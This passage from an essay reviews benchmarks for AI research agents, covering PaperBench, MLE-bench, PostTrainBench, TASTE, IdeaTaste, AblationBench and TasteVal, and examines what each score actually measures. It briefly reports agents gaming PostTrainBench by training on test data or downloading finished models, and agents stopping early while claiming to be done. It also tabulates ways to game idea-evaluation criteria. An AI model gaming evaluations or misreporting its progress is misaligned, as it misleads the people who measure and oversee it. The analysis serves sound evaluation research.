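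None of these checks measures debugging directly. A test would catch the data-loading bug in the filter project only if somebody had thought to compare the files that the two sets of runs loaded. The code would pass a check that it runs. A held-out metric would show no improvement over the baseline, as it would for a useless filter. A Result Match requirement would catch the bug if the original paper had found that filtering helped, but new research has no known result to match.

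Despite these gaps, implementation is still the best-covered component, probably because code is much easier to check than other work. A script can compute a model's accuracy without human review. Grading the steps of a replication takes far more work. Starace and colleagues spent several weeks on the requirements for each paper and found that an expert took tens of hours to grade one attempt. They therefore built a language-model judge, which cost about $66 per submission. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.83 against human grades, compared with 0.49 for random guessing.

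Other components have no answer to check against. To grade the choice of a problem, an evaluator would have to carry out the rejected projects too, to see what they would have yielded. Checking novelty requires searching everything anyone has already tried. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined the public record for 24 research systems and found released code for 83% of them, but a reported method of checking novelty for only 38%.

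Test builders also choose tasks for convenience. Kaggle competitions come with a metric and a leaderboard, and published papers come with results, which can be used to score an agent's work. The same tasks are also useful for training. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* describes a system that generates executable post-training tasks in bulk for models to attempt and learn from. If developers train mainly on work that a program can check, agents may improve fastest at the work that benchmarks already cover best, and their scores would then overstate progress on other parts of research.

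### What 93% on PaperBench Code-Dev covers

PaperBench Code-Dev is a cheaper version of PaperBench in which the judge grades only the Code Development requirements and nobody runs the submission. This removes the need for expensive GPUs and cuts the grading cost to about $10 per paper. An agent may still run and fix its code, but the task doesn't require it, so the table has a dash for debugging.

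Alibaba's Qwen team reports a score of 93.0 for Qwen3.8-Max. The results table labels the test "PaperBench", and a footnote identifies it as the Code-Dev version, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. The best score on the full benchmark's main test in 2025 was 21.0%, so a reader who missed the footnote could easily think that AI had gone from replicating a fifth of a paper to replicating nearly all of it. As *ARE-bench* points out, the scoring behind the 93.0 did not check whether the code runs or reproduces the paper's results.

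How much that matters depends on how well one score predicts the other, and the only published comparison uses an old model. With the same agent software, OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full test. Across o1's attempts the two scores had a correlation of 0.48, so Code-Dev explained less than a quarter of the variation in full scores (0.48² ≈ 0.23). Starace and colleagues fitted this line:

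full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05

The fitted line gives a full score of 0.47 for a Code-Dev score of 0.93. This is unreliable as a forecast for Qwen3.8-Max, because the line was fitted to a weak model whose average scores were far from 0.93. A model that writes nearly everything correctly may also get its code to run much more often. But the figure does show how large the gap can be between writing code that looks right and reproducing a paper.

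The judge can also miss faults. The original judge often could not fit a whole submission into its context, so it ranked the files by relevance and read the top ten. If the line that loads the wrong data were in the eleventh file, the judge would never see it. Even a judge that read every file would have to detect the fault without seeing any output.

In Qwen's own table of five models, the ranking depends on the test. Qwen3.8-Max comes first on Code-Dev, which tests writing code for other people's methods, but fourth on MLS-Bench-Lite, a 30-task version of MLS-Bench, which tests improving on existing methods. It scores 41.0 on MLS-Bench-Lite, where Anthropic's Fable 5 leads with 49.9. Scores on the two benchmarks aren't on the same scale, since MLS-Bench gives about 50 for matching the best human methods. The other models' MLS-Bench-Lite scores also come from a public leaderboard, possibly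 with different settings.

### Work that the tasks leave out

Every benchmark coded in the table supplies the research problem, so an agent can get full marks on all of them without ever deciding that a question isn't worth asking.

The other half of prioritization, dividing up time and computing power, affects most of the scores, but no benchmark in the table scores it separately. Starace and colleagues had to read the logs to find that none of their agents planned sensibly for the limited time, and that all but one often stopped early, claiming either to have finished or to have hit a problem they couldn't solve. The scores would have looked the same if the agents had simply been bad at coding. *ResearchGym* (2026), which has five tasks with 39 sub-tasks, also follows agents through repeated rounds of ideas and experiments.

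Benchmarks cover communication least well. A benchmark that collects a file of predictions can't detect an overstated conclusion like the one in the filter project, because the agent never makes a claim. FIRE-Bench requires the agent to state a conclusion and compares its content with the published finding, but gives no credit for explaining the evidence or its limits.

Most tasks also start from scratch. In a real project, an agent may inherit a half-finished script, three versions of the results, and a decision from last week about which data to exclude. An agent that excels at Kaggle competitions could still break a colleague's experiment by tidying up a file. A few recent benchmarks, including *ARE-bench*, test agents on individual requests within unfinished projects.

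### Whether a hard final score tests everything

Test builders can reasonably argue that separate scores for each research skill are unnecessary because the skills depend on each other, so a sufficiently difficult final target should exercise all of them. Lupidi and colleagues argue that an agent has to excel at every step of the scientific method to do well on AIRS-Bench.

A task's final score partly reflects the component skills that the task leaves to the agent. An agent that misreads its validation results will submit the wrong model, and one that can't debug may have nothing to submit. A very high score, earned without cheating, is good evidence that the agent can combine these skills well enough for that task.

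Strength in one component can make up for weakness in another. On MLE-bench, for example, a system can score higher by organizing its search better. The benchmark's first reference agent, using o1-preview, won medals in 16.9% of the competitions. According to *ScienceFlow* (2026), a later system that manages seven candidate solutions in parallel reached 63.1%. Some of the rise may come from better models. But a system that can try many approaches and keep the best one has less need to pick a good one at the start, so its medals are weaker evidence that it has good ideas.

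Agents can also raise their scores in ways that have little to do with research skill. In *PostTrainBench*, some trained on the test set or downloaded a finished model instead of training their own. When Lyu and colleagues removed the limit on model size, agents sometimes scored higher by submitting larger models, some of which beat the best human method. Removing the limit didn't consistently raise average scores, but it made individual high scores hard to interpret.

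A low score is even less informative. On AIRS-Bench, two agents submitted valid solutions at almost the same rate (79.5% and 80.0%), but their average scores were 0.18 and 0.40, on a scale where 1 matches the best published result. Getting code to work evidently wasn't the main difference. The gap could come from ideas, design, analysis or the search software around the models, and the scores don't show which.

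PostTrainBench has the same problem with newer models. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, starting from one raw Qwen model, reached 93.5 on a test of calling software functions, where Qwen's official assistant version scored 84.0. On open-ended chat, it reached 13.6, compared with 49.2 for the official version. The agent may have found poor training data for chat, misjudged its intermediate results, or stopped too soon.

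Lyu and colleagues lock the evaluation code, cap the model's size, and let the agent edit only the part under study. Each task also includes at least three strong human methods, which must reproduce their published performance under the same restrictions. These controls make it much easier to attribute a gain in the final score to the agent's method, but the agent no longer designs the comparison, chooses the baselines, or decides how many seeds to use.

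Supplying that work can hide a weakness. When *FIRE-Bench* left the design and conclusions to agents, most failures came from planning the research and drawing conclusions, rather than from writing or running the code. In an additional experiment, Lyu and colleagues gave agents more control over their computing budget on five language-model tasks. Instead of the usual three full-size training runs, an agent could divide the computing power of the first two among as many as 20 test runs, and choose a smaller model or less training data for each. Only one of the five models, GPT-5.4, improved, and it used little of the budget. Claude Opus 4.6 used a lot of it and did worse than before. Five tasks are too few to rank the models on this skill, but most of them apparently make these decisions badly, which the fixed schedule had hidden.

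## Experiments on choosing research questions and ideas

Scoring a choice of research question requires a criterion for what makes a choice good. Experiments on ideation and prioritization have used four: whether experts prefer the idea, whether the resulting paper collects citations, whether other researchers later publish something similar, and whether the idea works when someone carries it out.

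An idea can easily do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. For example, experts might find the idea of filtering web text dull, dozens of groups might publish on it the following year, and filtering might still make no difference in a careful experiment.

### What experts prefer

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals in answer to 45 AI safety questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Baig and colleagues kept three proposals per question, 135 in total.

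Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal was scored by four of them, first alone and then again after they discussed their disagreements in pairs. The time allotted averaged about ten minutes per proposal.

Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair only 53% of the time, against 50% by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs covering 50 proposals, and that researcher's preference counted as the right answer for each pair.

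They estimate that researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion agree with 77% of these answers. Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, agreed with 60% of them.

Those percentages have wide margins of error. With one judgment per pair, the standard error of Fable 5's score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) ≈ 0.051, so the 95% margin is about 10 points either way. The human estimate, from 85 pairs, has a margin of about 9 points. If the two errors are independent, the 17-point gap has a margin of about 13 points.

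Even this is too generous, because it treats the pairs as independent although some proposals appear in ten of them. Baig and colleagues also removed every pair that contained any of the four most frequent proposals. On the remaining 52 pairs, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%, a difference too small to be confident about with so few pairs.

Another problem is that the top score was picked from 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, the best would have reached about 60% between a third and a half of the time. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort, which is some evidence that it was doing more than guessing. But the ranking is still weak evidence of which models are better at the task. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% when predicting a particular researcher's verdict and 62% when giving its own opinion.

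Filtering for agreement also narrows what the test measures. Someone choosing a project often has to decide between several decent ideas, and the filter removes these close calls. It also removes many of the odd or risky proposals that experts feel unsure about. The remaining items test the ability to see large differences in quality as this group of researchers sees them. A single researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers, so the test reflects one person's view to a considerable extent. Some filtering was still unavoidable, because there is no right answer to mark a model against if experts agree no more often than chance.

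Baig and colleagues had five models compare the proposals in each pair for importance, tractability and novelty, which gives some idea of what the researchers were rewarding. The researchers tended to prefer the proposal that the models rated more novel, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.51. They also tended to prefer the one that the models rated as less likely to be finished by a two-person team. The instructions probably encouraged this second preference by telling researchers not to worry if a proposal didn't quite fit the time available.

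Some of the models' errors had little to do with taste. In 18 of the pairs, both proposals were written for the same question, and hiding that question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 points. The models had been grading how well each proposal answered the question, although the instructions said to ignore this. In Messick's terms, a habit of following the prompt contaminated the measurement.

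In a small blind trial in December 2025, Baig and colleagues also chose two of 40 model-written proposals and entered them in the selection round for a real research fellowship. Nobody noticed that a model had written them. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last.

### What gets cited

Citations offer a way to avoid asking experts. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) defines the impact of a paper *p* as the number of citations it can expect over its whole future:

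*I*(*p*) = E[*c*₁(*p*)] + E[*c*₂(*p*)] + E[*c*₃(*p*)] + …

Here *c*ₜ(*p*) is the number of new citations in year *t*, and E is the expected value. By this definition, a model has strong taste if it is good at both judging which ideas will have more impact and proposing high-impact ideas. Nobody can observe an expected value or an infinite sum, so any test has to use the citations that papers have received so far.

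TastyBench, a small benchmark from 2025, tests research taste using citation velocity, the rate at which a paper collects citations. It ranks 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by this measure. One model reduced each abstract to its core idea, leaving out the results, and other models then chose between pairs of ideas. A model showed taste if the ranking implied by its choices correlated with the ranking by velocity. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about equally badly, and longer summaries of the methods didn't help much.

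The makers call citation velocity a flawed metric and decline to conclude that the models have worse taste than people. They chose it because it needs no experts and favours improvements that other researchers can use quickly, but that preference is also a bias. A filter that anyone can download will collect citations faster than a careful demonstration that filtering doesn't help, even if the demonstration saves more people from wasting time. The laboratory's fame and the topic's popularity also affect citations, and a summary of the core idea leaves out the laboratory's fame.

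The task was also harder because all the papers had at least 20 citations. This excluded what should be the easiest comparison, between a successful idea and one that was ignored.

### What other researchers go on to publish

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared models with whole research communities. They collected the literature of four areas of AI, including code generation and automated research, up to the end of 2025. Agents built on six models searched this literature and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. Zhong and colleagues then compared the proposals with about 11,600 papers the same communities produced between January and August 2026.

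To compare ideas, a language model summarizes each paper and proposal under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A second model compares each human paper with the five most similar proposals and records the headings under which at least one proposal matches. Each heading has a weight of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of human papers that match another human paper under that heading, so rarer matches count for more. For papers on machine learning systems, *p* is about 28% for the problem and 4% for the approach, which gives weights of 1.8 and 4.6.

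The "human level" is the score that the 2026 papers get when Zhong and colleagues compare them with each other. For ideas it is only 11% to 14%, so even researchers working in the same area in the same year rarely have the same idea. On average, the agents reached 18% of the human level on ideas and 26% on the literature they cited.

The agents found the problems that people were working on much more often than the solutions. For example, some models are made up of many "experts", only a few of which process any given word, and fetching an expert that isn't already in fast memory takes time. A 2026 paper dealt with this by retraining the part of the model that picks experts so that it reuses recent ones. One of the agents' proposals was to leave the model unchanged, predict which experts it would need next, and fetch them early. This counts as matching the problem but not the approach. The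 proposed approach may still be good, and only running both would show which is better.

If research taste is scored by how closely proposals match what a community publishes, an idea that is two years early gets the same score as a bad one. Published work reflects thousands of decisions by informed people, so a model whose proposals never resemble any of it is probably missing something. But published work also reflects fashion, funding and which tools were recently released.

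Zhong and colleagues tested this objection. Eleven reviewers assessed 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without being told which were which. Half of the proposals had a matching paper, and half of the papers had a matching proposal. Reviewers rated expected success on a scale from 0 to 100. Matched proposals scored 15 points below their human counterparts, and unmatched proposals scored 26 points below the unmatched papers. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are mostly weaker directions rather than opportunities people had overlooked.

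The evidence for this is fairly weak. The gap in overall rating was the same 11 points in both groups, and the "expected success" scores were guesses, since nobody ran the proposals. Reviewers identified 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, which may have influenced their scores. The human ideas had also already become papers, while the AI proposals had not gone through any similar selection.

A comparison between models casts more serious doubt on the matching score. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six, matched more human ideas than any other model but received by far the lowest overall rating from reviewers, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and received 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. A developer who chose an idea generator by matching score would therefore have picked the model whose ideas reviewers rated lowest. Perhaps vague proposals match other people's work more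 easily than specific ones do.

Some of the shortfall may reflect the agents having less information, rather than worse taste. Researchers in 2026 could read each other's latest papers and react to new models, while the agents had only the literature up to the end of 2025. However, the four models that might have seen 2026 papers in training matched fewer human ideas than the two that could not have, so extra information doesn't automatically raise the score.

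### What happens when someone carries out the idea

In an earlier study, expert reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human experts. In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 experienced researchers to carry out research ideas. Each researcher chose a topic and was randomly assigned an idea on it. Nineteen of the ideas came from human experts and 24 from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the researchers did not know the source of their idea.

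The participants each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. The design varies one component, the idea, and keeps the rest of the project as constant as possible.

The table compares reviewers' average scores for the written ideas with their scores for the finished projects, on a scale from 1 to 10.

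| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures, but ended up lower on all of them. Their scores dropped more than those of the human ideas, and the difference is statistically significant on every measure. The human ideas' final lead is not statistically significant when each project counts once. It is significant on most measures when each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but four or five reviews of the same project are not independent evidence. The study therefore clearly shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but only suggests that the human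 ideas were better.

Si and colleagues checked whether their changes to the ideas were the cause. Six of the AI ideas had proposed studies with human participants, often native speakers or other experts, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Excluding those six did not change the conclusions. A better explanation is that reviewers tend to assume a written idea will work. Reviewers who could see results noticed missing baselines, high computing requirements and methods that barely beat a simple prompt.

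All the ideas were new ways to prompt language models, so the result may not extend to projects that involve training. The model is also more than two years old. Because the researchers had to keep the assigned method, the study tested ideas without the prioritization that normally follows. A researcher whose first experiments look hopeless would usually change the method or drop the project long before spending 100 hours on it.

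An idea's value also depends on the agent that implements it. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) gave a GPT-4o agent ideas from leading papers and from the reports of top competition entrants. Neither these ideas nor those from another AI system consistently improved the agent's results, perhaps because GPT-4o could not implement them.

Advice can also help for reasons unrelated to its content. In *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), one model writes code for MLE-bench competitions and can ask another for ideas. On 22 of the easier tasks, the coding model averaged 68.7 when the reply was always that there were no suggestions, and 75.0 when the reply was always to keep improving the solution. An experiment that attributed such a gain to good ideas would be measuring the effect of encouragement instead.

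Since a hundred hours per idea is too long for routine testing, some researchers ask models to predict outcomes instead. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses public leaderboards to build 11,488 pairs of published ideas, and the model must pick the one in each pair that scored higher on a benchmark. *TasteVal* (2026) includes a test in which models predict the score of a single proposed experiment. These tests have objective answers, but they cover only part of the judgment involved, because a model can predict which idea will score higher without being able to tell whether the problem is worth working on.

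### Whether it helps to have varied ideas

Trying several ideas makes up for poor judgment about which is best only if the ideas differ. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025) studied the role of these differences on MLE-bench, first by looking for a correlation and then by experiment.

For the correlation, Audran-Reiss and colleagues collected 11,000 runs by agents based on six models. Each agent begins a task by drafting up to five solutions, and they recorded the type of machine learning model that the agent planned to use in each draft. They measured variety by Shannon entropy, −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of drafts that use type *i*. The entropy is 0 if every draft uses the same type and 2 if the drafts divide equally among four types.

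Agents with more varied drafts won more medals, but the agents fell into two clusters. Those based on the three stronger models averaged 3.5 different types per task, and those based on the three weaker ones averaged 2.8. A stronger model could easily have more varied ideas and write better code without one causing the other.

The experiment compared agents that used the same model but had different instructions. The normal agents were told to vary their ideas and to make later drafts more complex, while the modified agents were told to propose similar ideas. As intended, the modified agents' ideas varied less, and the share of tasks on which an agent used no more than two types rose from 40% to 70%. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points with one kind of agent software and by 8.4 with another.

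So variety seems to have a causal effect, but much of that effect came from giving agents alternatives when they couldn't implement an idea. Audran-Reiss and colleagues estimate that two competitions account for about half of the fall in medals. Both competitions involve rewriting text in a standard form, and the modified agents kept trying to use the T5 model, failing to get it working and running out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to fall back on.

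The modified instructions also dropped the request for increasing complexity, so variety was not the only thing that changed. Audran-Reiss and colleagues suggest using separate models for ideas and code in future. They expect ideation to matter more as agents get better at coding, because agents will need variety to explore possible solutions, not just to find one they can implement.

### How the four criteria compare

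Each criterion rewards something that people want from a good idea, and each leaves a way to score well without much judgment.

| Criterion | What it rewards | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert preference | Looking new and important to a particular group | Learn the raters' favourite topics and techniques |
| Citations | Being useful to many people soon | Choose a crowded topic |
| Later publications | Resembling what the field does next | Write general proposals about popular problems |
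| Results after execution | Working in the hands of a particular implementer | Suggest a small change to a method that already works |

Baig and colleagues have already observed the first kind of gaming. When they showed models examples of the researchers' past ratings, some models used crude rules about which techniques a given researcher liked. For example, one model wrote that a researcher tended to mark down proposals that relied heavily on synthetic data.

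No two of the criteria have been shown to agree well. Si and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between expert opinion and results. In most cases, the scores for the written ideas correlated only weakly with the scores for the finished projects, and for the AI ideas the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. The later scores were also expert opinions, though informed by the results, so one might have expected them to agree with the earlier scores more than independent measures would.

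Zhong and colleagues found that reviewers expected proposals that matched later publications to succeed more often than unmatched ones, but the model that matched best had the lowest ratings. Neither this study nor Si and colleagues' study compares its scores with citations. The comparison would be fairly easy for the projects in Si and colleagues' study that researchers later developed into papers, although there may be too few to show much.

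The criteria can all be valid despite their low agreement if they measure different qualities. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) scored AI-generated ideas separately for originality and feasibility, and found systems that did well on one and poorly on the other. If a good idea has to be both, expert reviews of proposals may mainly measure originality, and execution studies may mainly measure feasibility. A single score for "ideation" would then depend on which quality the evaluator measured.

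Prioritization is even harder to measure, because the right choice depends on the state of a project and on who is doing it. Almost any other choice would have been better for the agents that kept failing to run T5, but a better programmer might have been right to choose it. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) comes closer to testing prioritization than the other tests do, by giving a model the context of a project and two plausible directions to take next. It describes the models' preferences but doesn't judge which choices were right.

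## Experiments on designing tests and interpreting results

After choosing a question, a researcher has to decide which experiments would answer it and then interpret the results. The least resource-intensive way to test a model on this is to have it plan an experiment on paper and compare the plan with what researchers did. Letting the model run a series of experiments and seeing how far it gets takes more resources.

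### Recovering the ablations in a published paper

For *AblationBench*, Abramovich and Chechik (2025) took 83 machine learning papers and cut everything after the method section. A model reads what remains and proposes up to five ablations. Other language models then judge whether each proposal matches an ablation the authors ran, meaning that it changes the same part of the method in a similar way. In the filter project, the model would read how the duplicate rule and the quality classifier work, and should at least propose removing each one.

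GPT-5.4, the best of seven models, recovered 52% of the ablations in the test papers, and 35% of its proposals matched one. Half the test papers have three ablations or fewer, and on those, a model that always makes five different proposals can hardly get more than 60% of them to match. Ten PhD students, who each planned ablations for one paper, scored 0.66 on a measure that combines the two percentages, compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.4. Much of their advantage came from making fewer bad proposals. However, the students could choose from 15 papers, and probably chose ones close to their own work.

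The models were much better at proposing to remove a component than to modify it. A modification requires a sensible substitute, and the models often suggested adjusting a numerical setting instead. For the quality classifier, this would mean trying a slightly different threshold when the useful test is to try a different kind of classifier.

A matching test gives no credit for a good ablation that a paper's authors didn't think of. Abramovich and Chechik checked how much this matters by examining 105 of GPT-5.4's proposals for a separate set of papers. Of these, 58 matched the authors' ablations, 7 were valuable additions, and 40 were neither. Counting the additions raises the share of good proposals from 55% to 62%, so the matching score underrated this model only slightly. It would underrate a model that designed better ablations than the authors by much more, because it treats the authors'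 choices as the best possible. Those choices also depend on page limits, reviewers' requests, and perhaps which ablations make the method look good.

In a second task, models propose ablations that are missing from a full paper, and their proposals are scored against reviewers' requests. GPT-5.4 came first again, but the order of the other models changed. Llama 3.1 405B rose from last of seven on the authors' ablations to third on the reviewers', while Qwen 3.5 fell from third to sixth. Abramovich and Chechik suggest that the first task rewards sticking closely to the text and the second rewards looking beyond it. The change in order may be partly noise, because scores on the second task are close together and the automatic judges agree only moderately with people. Even so, there is only weak convergent evidence that the two tasks measure the same skill.

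### Asking experts to rate the design

*ABGEN* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a model can design an ablation. The model reads a summary of a language-processing paper, including the main results, and the name of one component. It then describes an ablation of that component in at most 300 words. Experts rate the design from 1 to 5 on importance, faithfulness to the paper's setup, and soundness, so a good design need not resemble the authors' own. The experts see the authors' design only after giving their first scores.

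Zhao and colleagues also had two experts write designs for 20 of the examples, and raters scored these mixed in with the others without knowing the source. The experts' designs averaged 4.80 and the papers' own averaged 4.77, so other experts can evidently do as well as the authors. The best model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, averaged 4.11. The gap was largest on faithfulness (4.00 against 4.93), because models sometimes propose experiments that contradict the paper's setup. It was smallest on importance (4.23 against 4.65), but this was easier for the model because somebody had already picked a component worth studying. These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the gap may well be smaller now.

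Language models were poor substitutes for the expert raters. GPT-4.1-mini gave DeepSeek-R1's designs and the experts' designs almost identical marks on all three criteria. Zhao and colleagues tried 14 models as judges, and the best model's ratings of individual designs had a correlation of only 0.31 with the human ratings.

Neither benchmark tests the choice of baselines. The annotators for AblationBench were told to leave out comparisons with other methods, and Zhao and colleagues describe the paper's baselines to the model. This omission is serious because a weak baseline can make a useless method look good, and ablations won't expose it, since they compare a method only with versions of itself. Reviewers noticed missing baselines, among other faults, in the finished projects of Si and colleagues, but there is hardly any direct evidence on how well models choose baselines.

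### A researcher who never touches the code

A plan on paper is also never tested against results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn test design and interpretation together, over many rounds of experiments. Their standard is how well the experiments turn out, whereas the similarly named TASTE compares models' judgments with researchers' preferences.

Two agents divide the work in these experiments. The Researcher, the model under test, describes experiments in words and reads reports of the results. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 data-centre GPU and reports what happened without drawing conclusions. The Researcher can't see the code. Other models monitor the exchange, rejecting experiment descriptions that dictate the code or leave research decisions to the Coder, and reports that contain advice. A run ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours overall.

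Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret, but they published one they decided not to use, which closely resembles the filter project. The Researcher selects 500 million tokens (pieces of words) from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. A small language model is then trained on the selection, and the score is the model's average error on clean text in each language.

In a sample exchange, the Researcher starts with an unfiltered baseline that gives every language an equal share of about 55 million tokens. The Zulu text has only 12 million tokens, so the Researcher tells the Coder to repeat it until the share is full, which takes between four and five passes. If the Researcher had left this instruction out of the description, the Coder would have had to mark the experiment as failed and explain what was missing.

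Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand and barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task became the expert baseline.

### The compute multiplier

The main score is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needs ÷ GPU hours the model needs, to reach the same score

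Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how long each took to reach the final score of the weaker one. If the expert finishes after 40 hours with a score that the model passed after 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model instead finishes its 40 hours with a score that the expert reached after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. They combine runs and tasks with a geometric mean, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another average to 1. For models far from the experts' level, they compare against a model closer in age and convert the result.

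They tested 20 models on eight tasks, with six runs per task. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with a multiplier of 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). In the standard setup, it is the only model whose whole interval lies above 1. Fable 5.1 scored 1.72 and GPT-6 Astra 1.60, but their intervals extend down to about 0.75. The intervals are wide because there are few tasks and a model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the tasks.

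Until December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, regardless of how long the runs took, on a scale where 0 is a deliberately naive solution and 1 is the expert baseline. These scores have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant change in the trend.

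| Model | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

The two trends are compatible because improvements get slower as a run goes on. In an invented example, an expert reaches 0.90 after 10 hours, 0.95 after 20 and 1.00 after 40. A model that ends at 0.90 has a multiplier of 0.25 and one that ends at 1.00 has a multiplier of 1, so a final score only 11% higher corresponds to a multiplier four times as high.

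The table shows the same effect. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the final score roughly tripled and the multiplier rose about ninefold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the final score rose by only 63% while the multiplier rose about eightfold. A model that has already passed the expert's final score can also double its multiplier by reaching that score in half the time, without raising its own final score.

Some of the acceleration may therefore come from the shape of these curves near the experts' level, rather than from models improving faster. The multiplier is the right measure for estimating how much experimental computing power better judgment could save, while the final scores, where Opus 5.5 is 14% ahead, are more useful for judging whether the models find much better solutions than experts. The final scores don't rule out a recent acceleration. The most likely date for a break in their trend is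 also December 2025, but the evidence for a break is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12).

### Whether the split separates design from coding

Splitting the work might hold a model back, since a researcher who can't see the code has less information. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore had Opus 4.8 do all the tasks alone, with full access to its own code. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it directed another copy of itself. The 95% interval for their ratio is 0.69 to 1.67, so the split could still hurt or help a fair amount, but there is no sign of a large handicap. Working alone, the model did about three times as many training runs but checked its score about half as often.

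This is good evidence that the split doesn't hide ability, but not that it removes the influence of coding. Showing that would require repeating the test with a weaker Coder and checking whether the models kept the same order. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that the multiplier depends on the Coder.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each implement the same 66 ideas on smaller tasks. In 58 cases the two results differed by less than a quarter of the typical spread of outcomes, and in 25 they were identical. The exceptions were mostly vague ideas that left choices to the implementer, or runs that stopped too early. TasteVal's monitor is meant to reject vague descriptions, so the choice of Coder may matter little as long as it is competent. However, both implementers were strong models, and the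 tasks were old Kaggle competitions.

### What happens without a score to aim at

TasteVal gives the Researcher a validation score after every submission. Real projects often have no such measure, and working out how to tell whether something has improved is part of experimental design. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made versions of four of the tasks in which the model doesn't know the metric and never sees a score.

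Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Both fell by more than half, but with four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had the metric throughout, so these figures don't show how models would compare with people who also lacked it.

The two models' approaches are perhaps more informative than the averages. Both built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets resembling what it guessed the hidden test contained. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and its scores on that data often predicted its hidden test score poorly. Choosing a good measure seems to be a distinct part of design that benchmarks with a visible metric largely leave out.

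### No invented methods, from models or people

High scores might come from original ideas or from careful use of existing ones. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model with web access sort 540 of the tested models' final submissions into four classes. "Tuned" submissions follow a known recipe, "composed" ones combine known components, "modified" ones change the structure of a component, and "invented" ones include a component that doesn't exist in the literature.

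None of the 540 submissions counted as invented, nor did any of about 1,600 individual experiments from the most successful runs. Runs with a multiplier below 0.5 mostly produced tuned submissions, and better runs mostly produced composed ones. Modified submissions were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol.

The experts' submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, so the experts didn't invent anything either. The labels therefore don't show that the models lack an originality that experts have. Forty GPU hours on a fixed problem with a clear metric may favour combining known methods. The bar for invention may also be very high, because almost any component resembles something in the literature if the search is thorough enough. The labels do show that a model can beat this expert baseline without inventing anything.

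### Predicting what an experiment will show

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to use GPU hours to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this ability separately, using 1,173 experiments from the main runs. Each model read a description of an experiment and the earlier experiments in that run with their scores, then predicted the new validation score. They divided the prediction error by the typical change in score from one experiment to the next, so an error of 1 means the prediction was off by one typical change.

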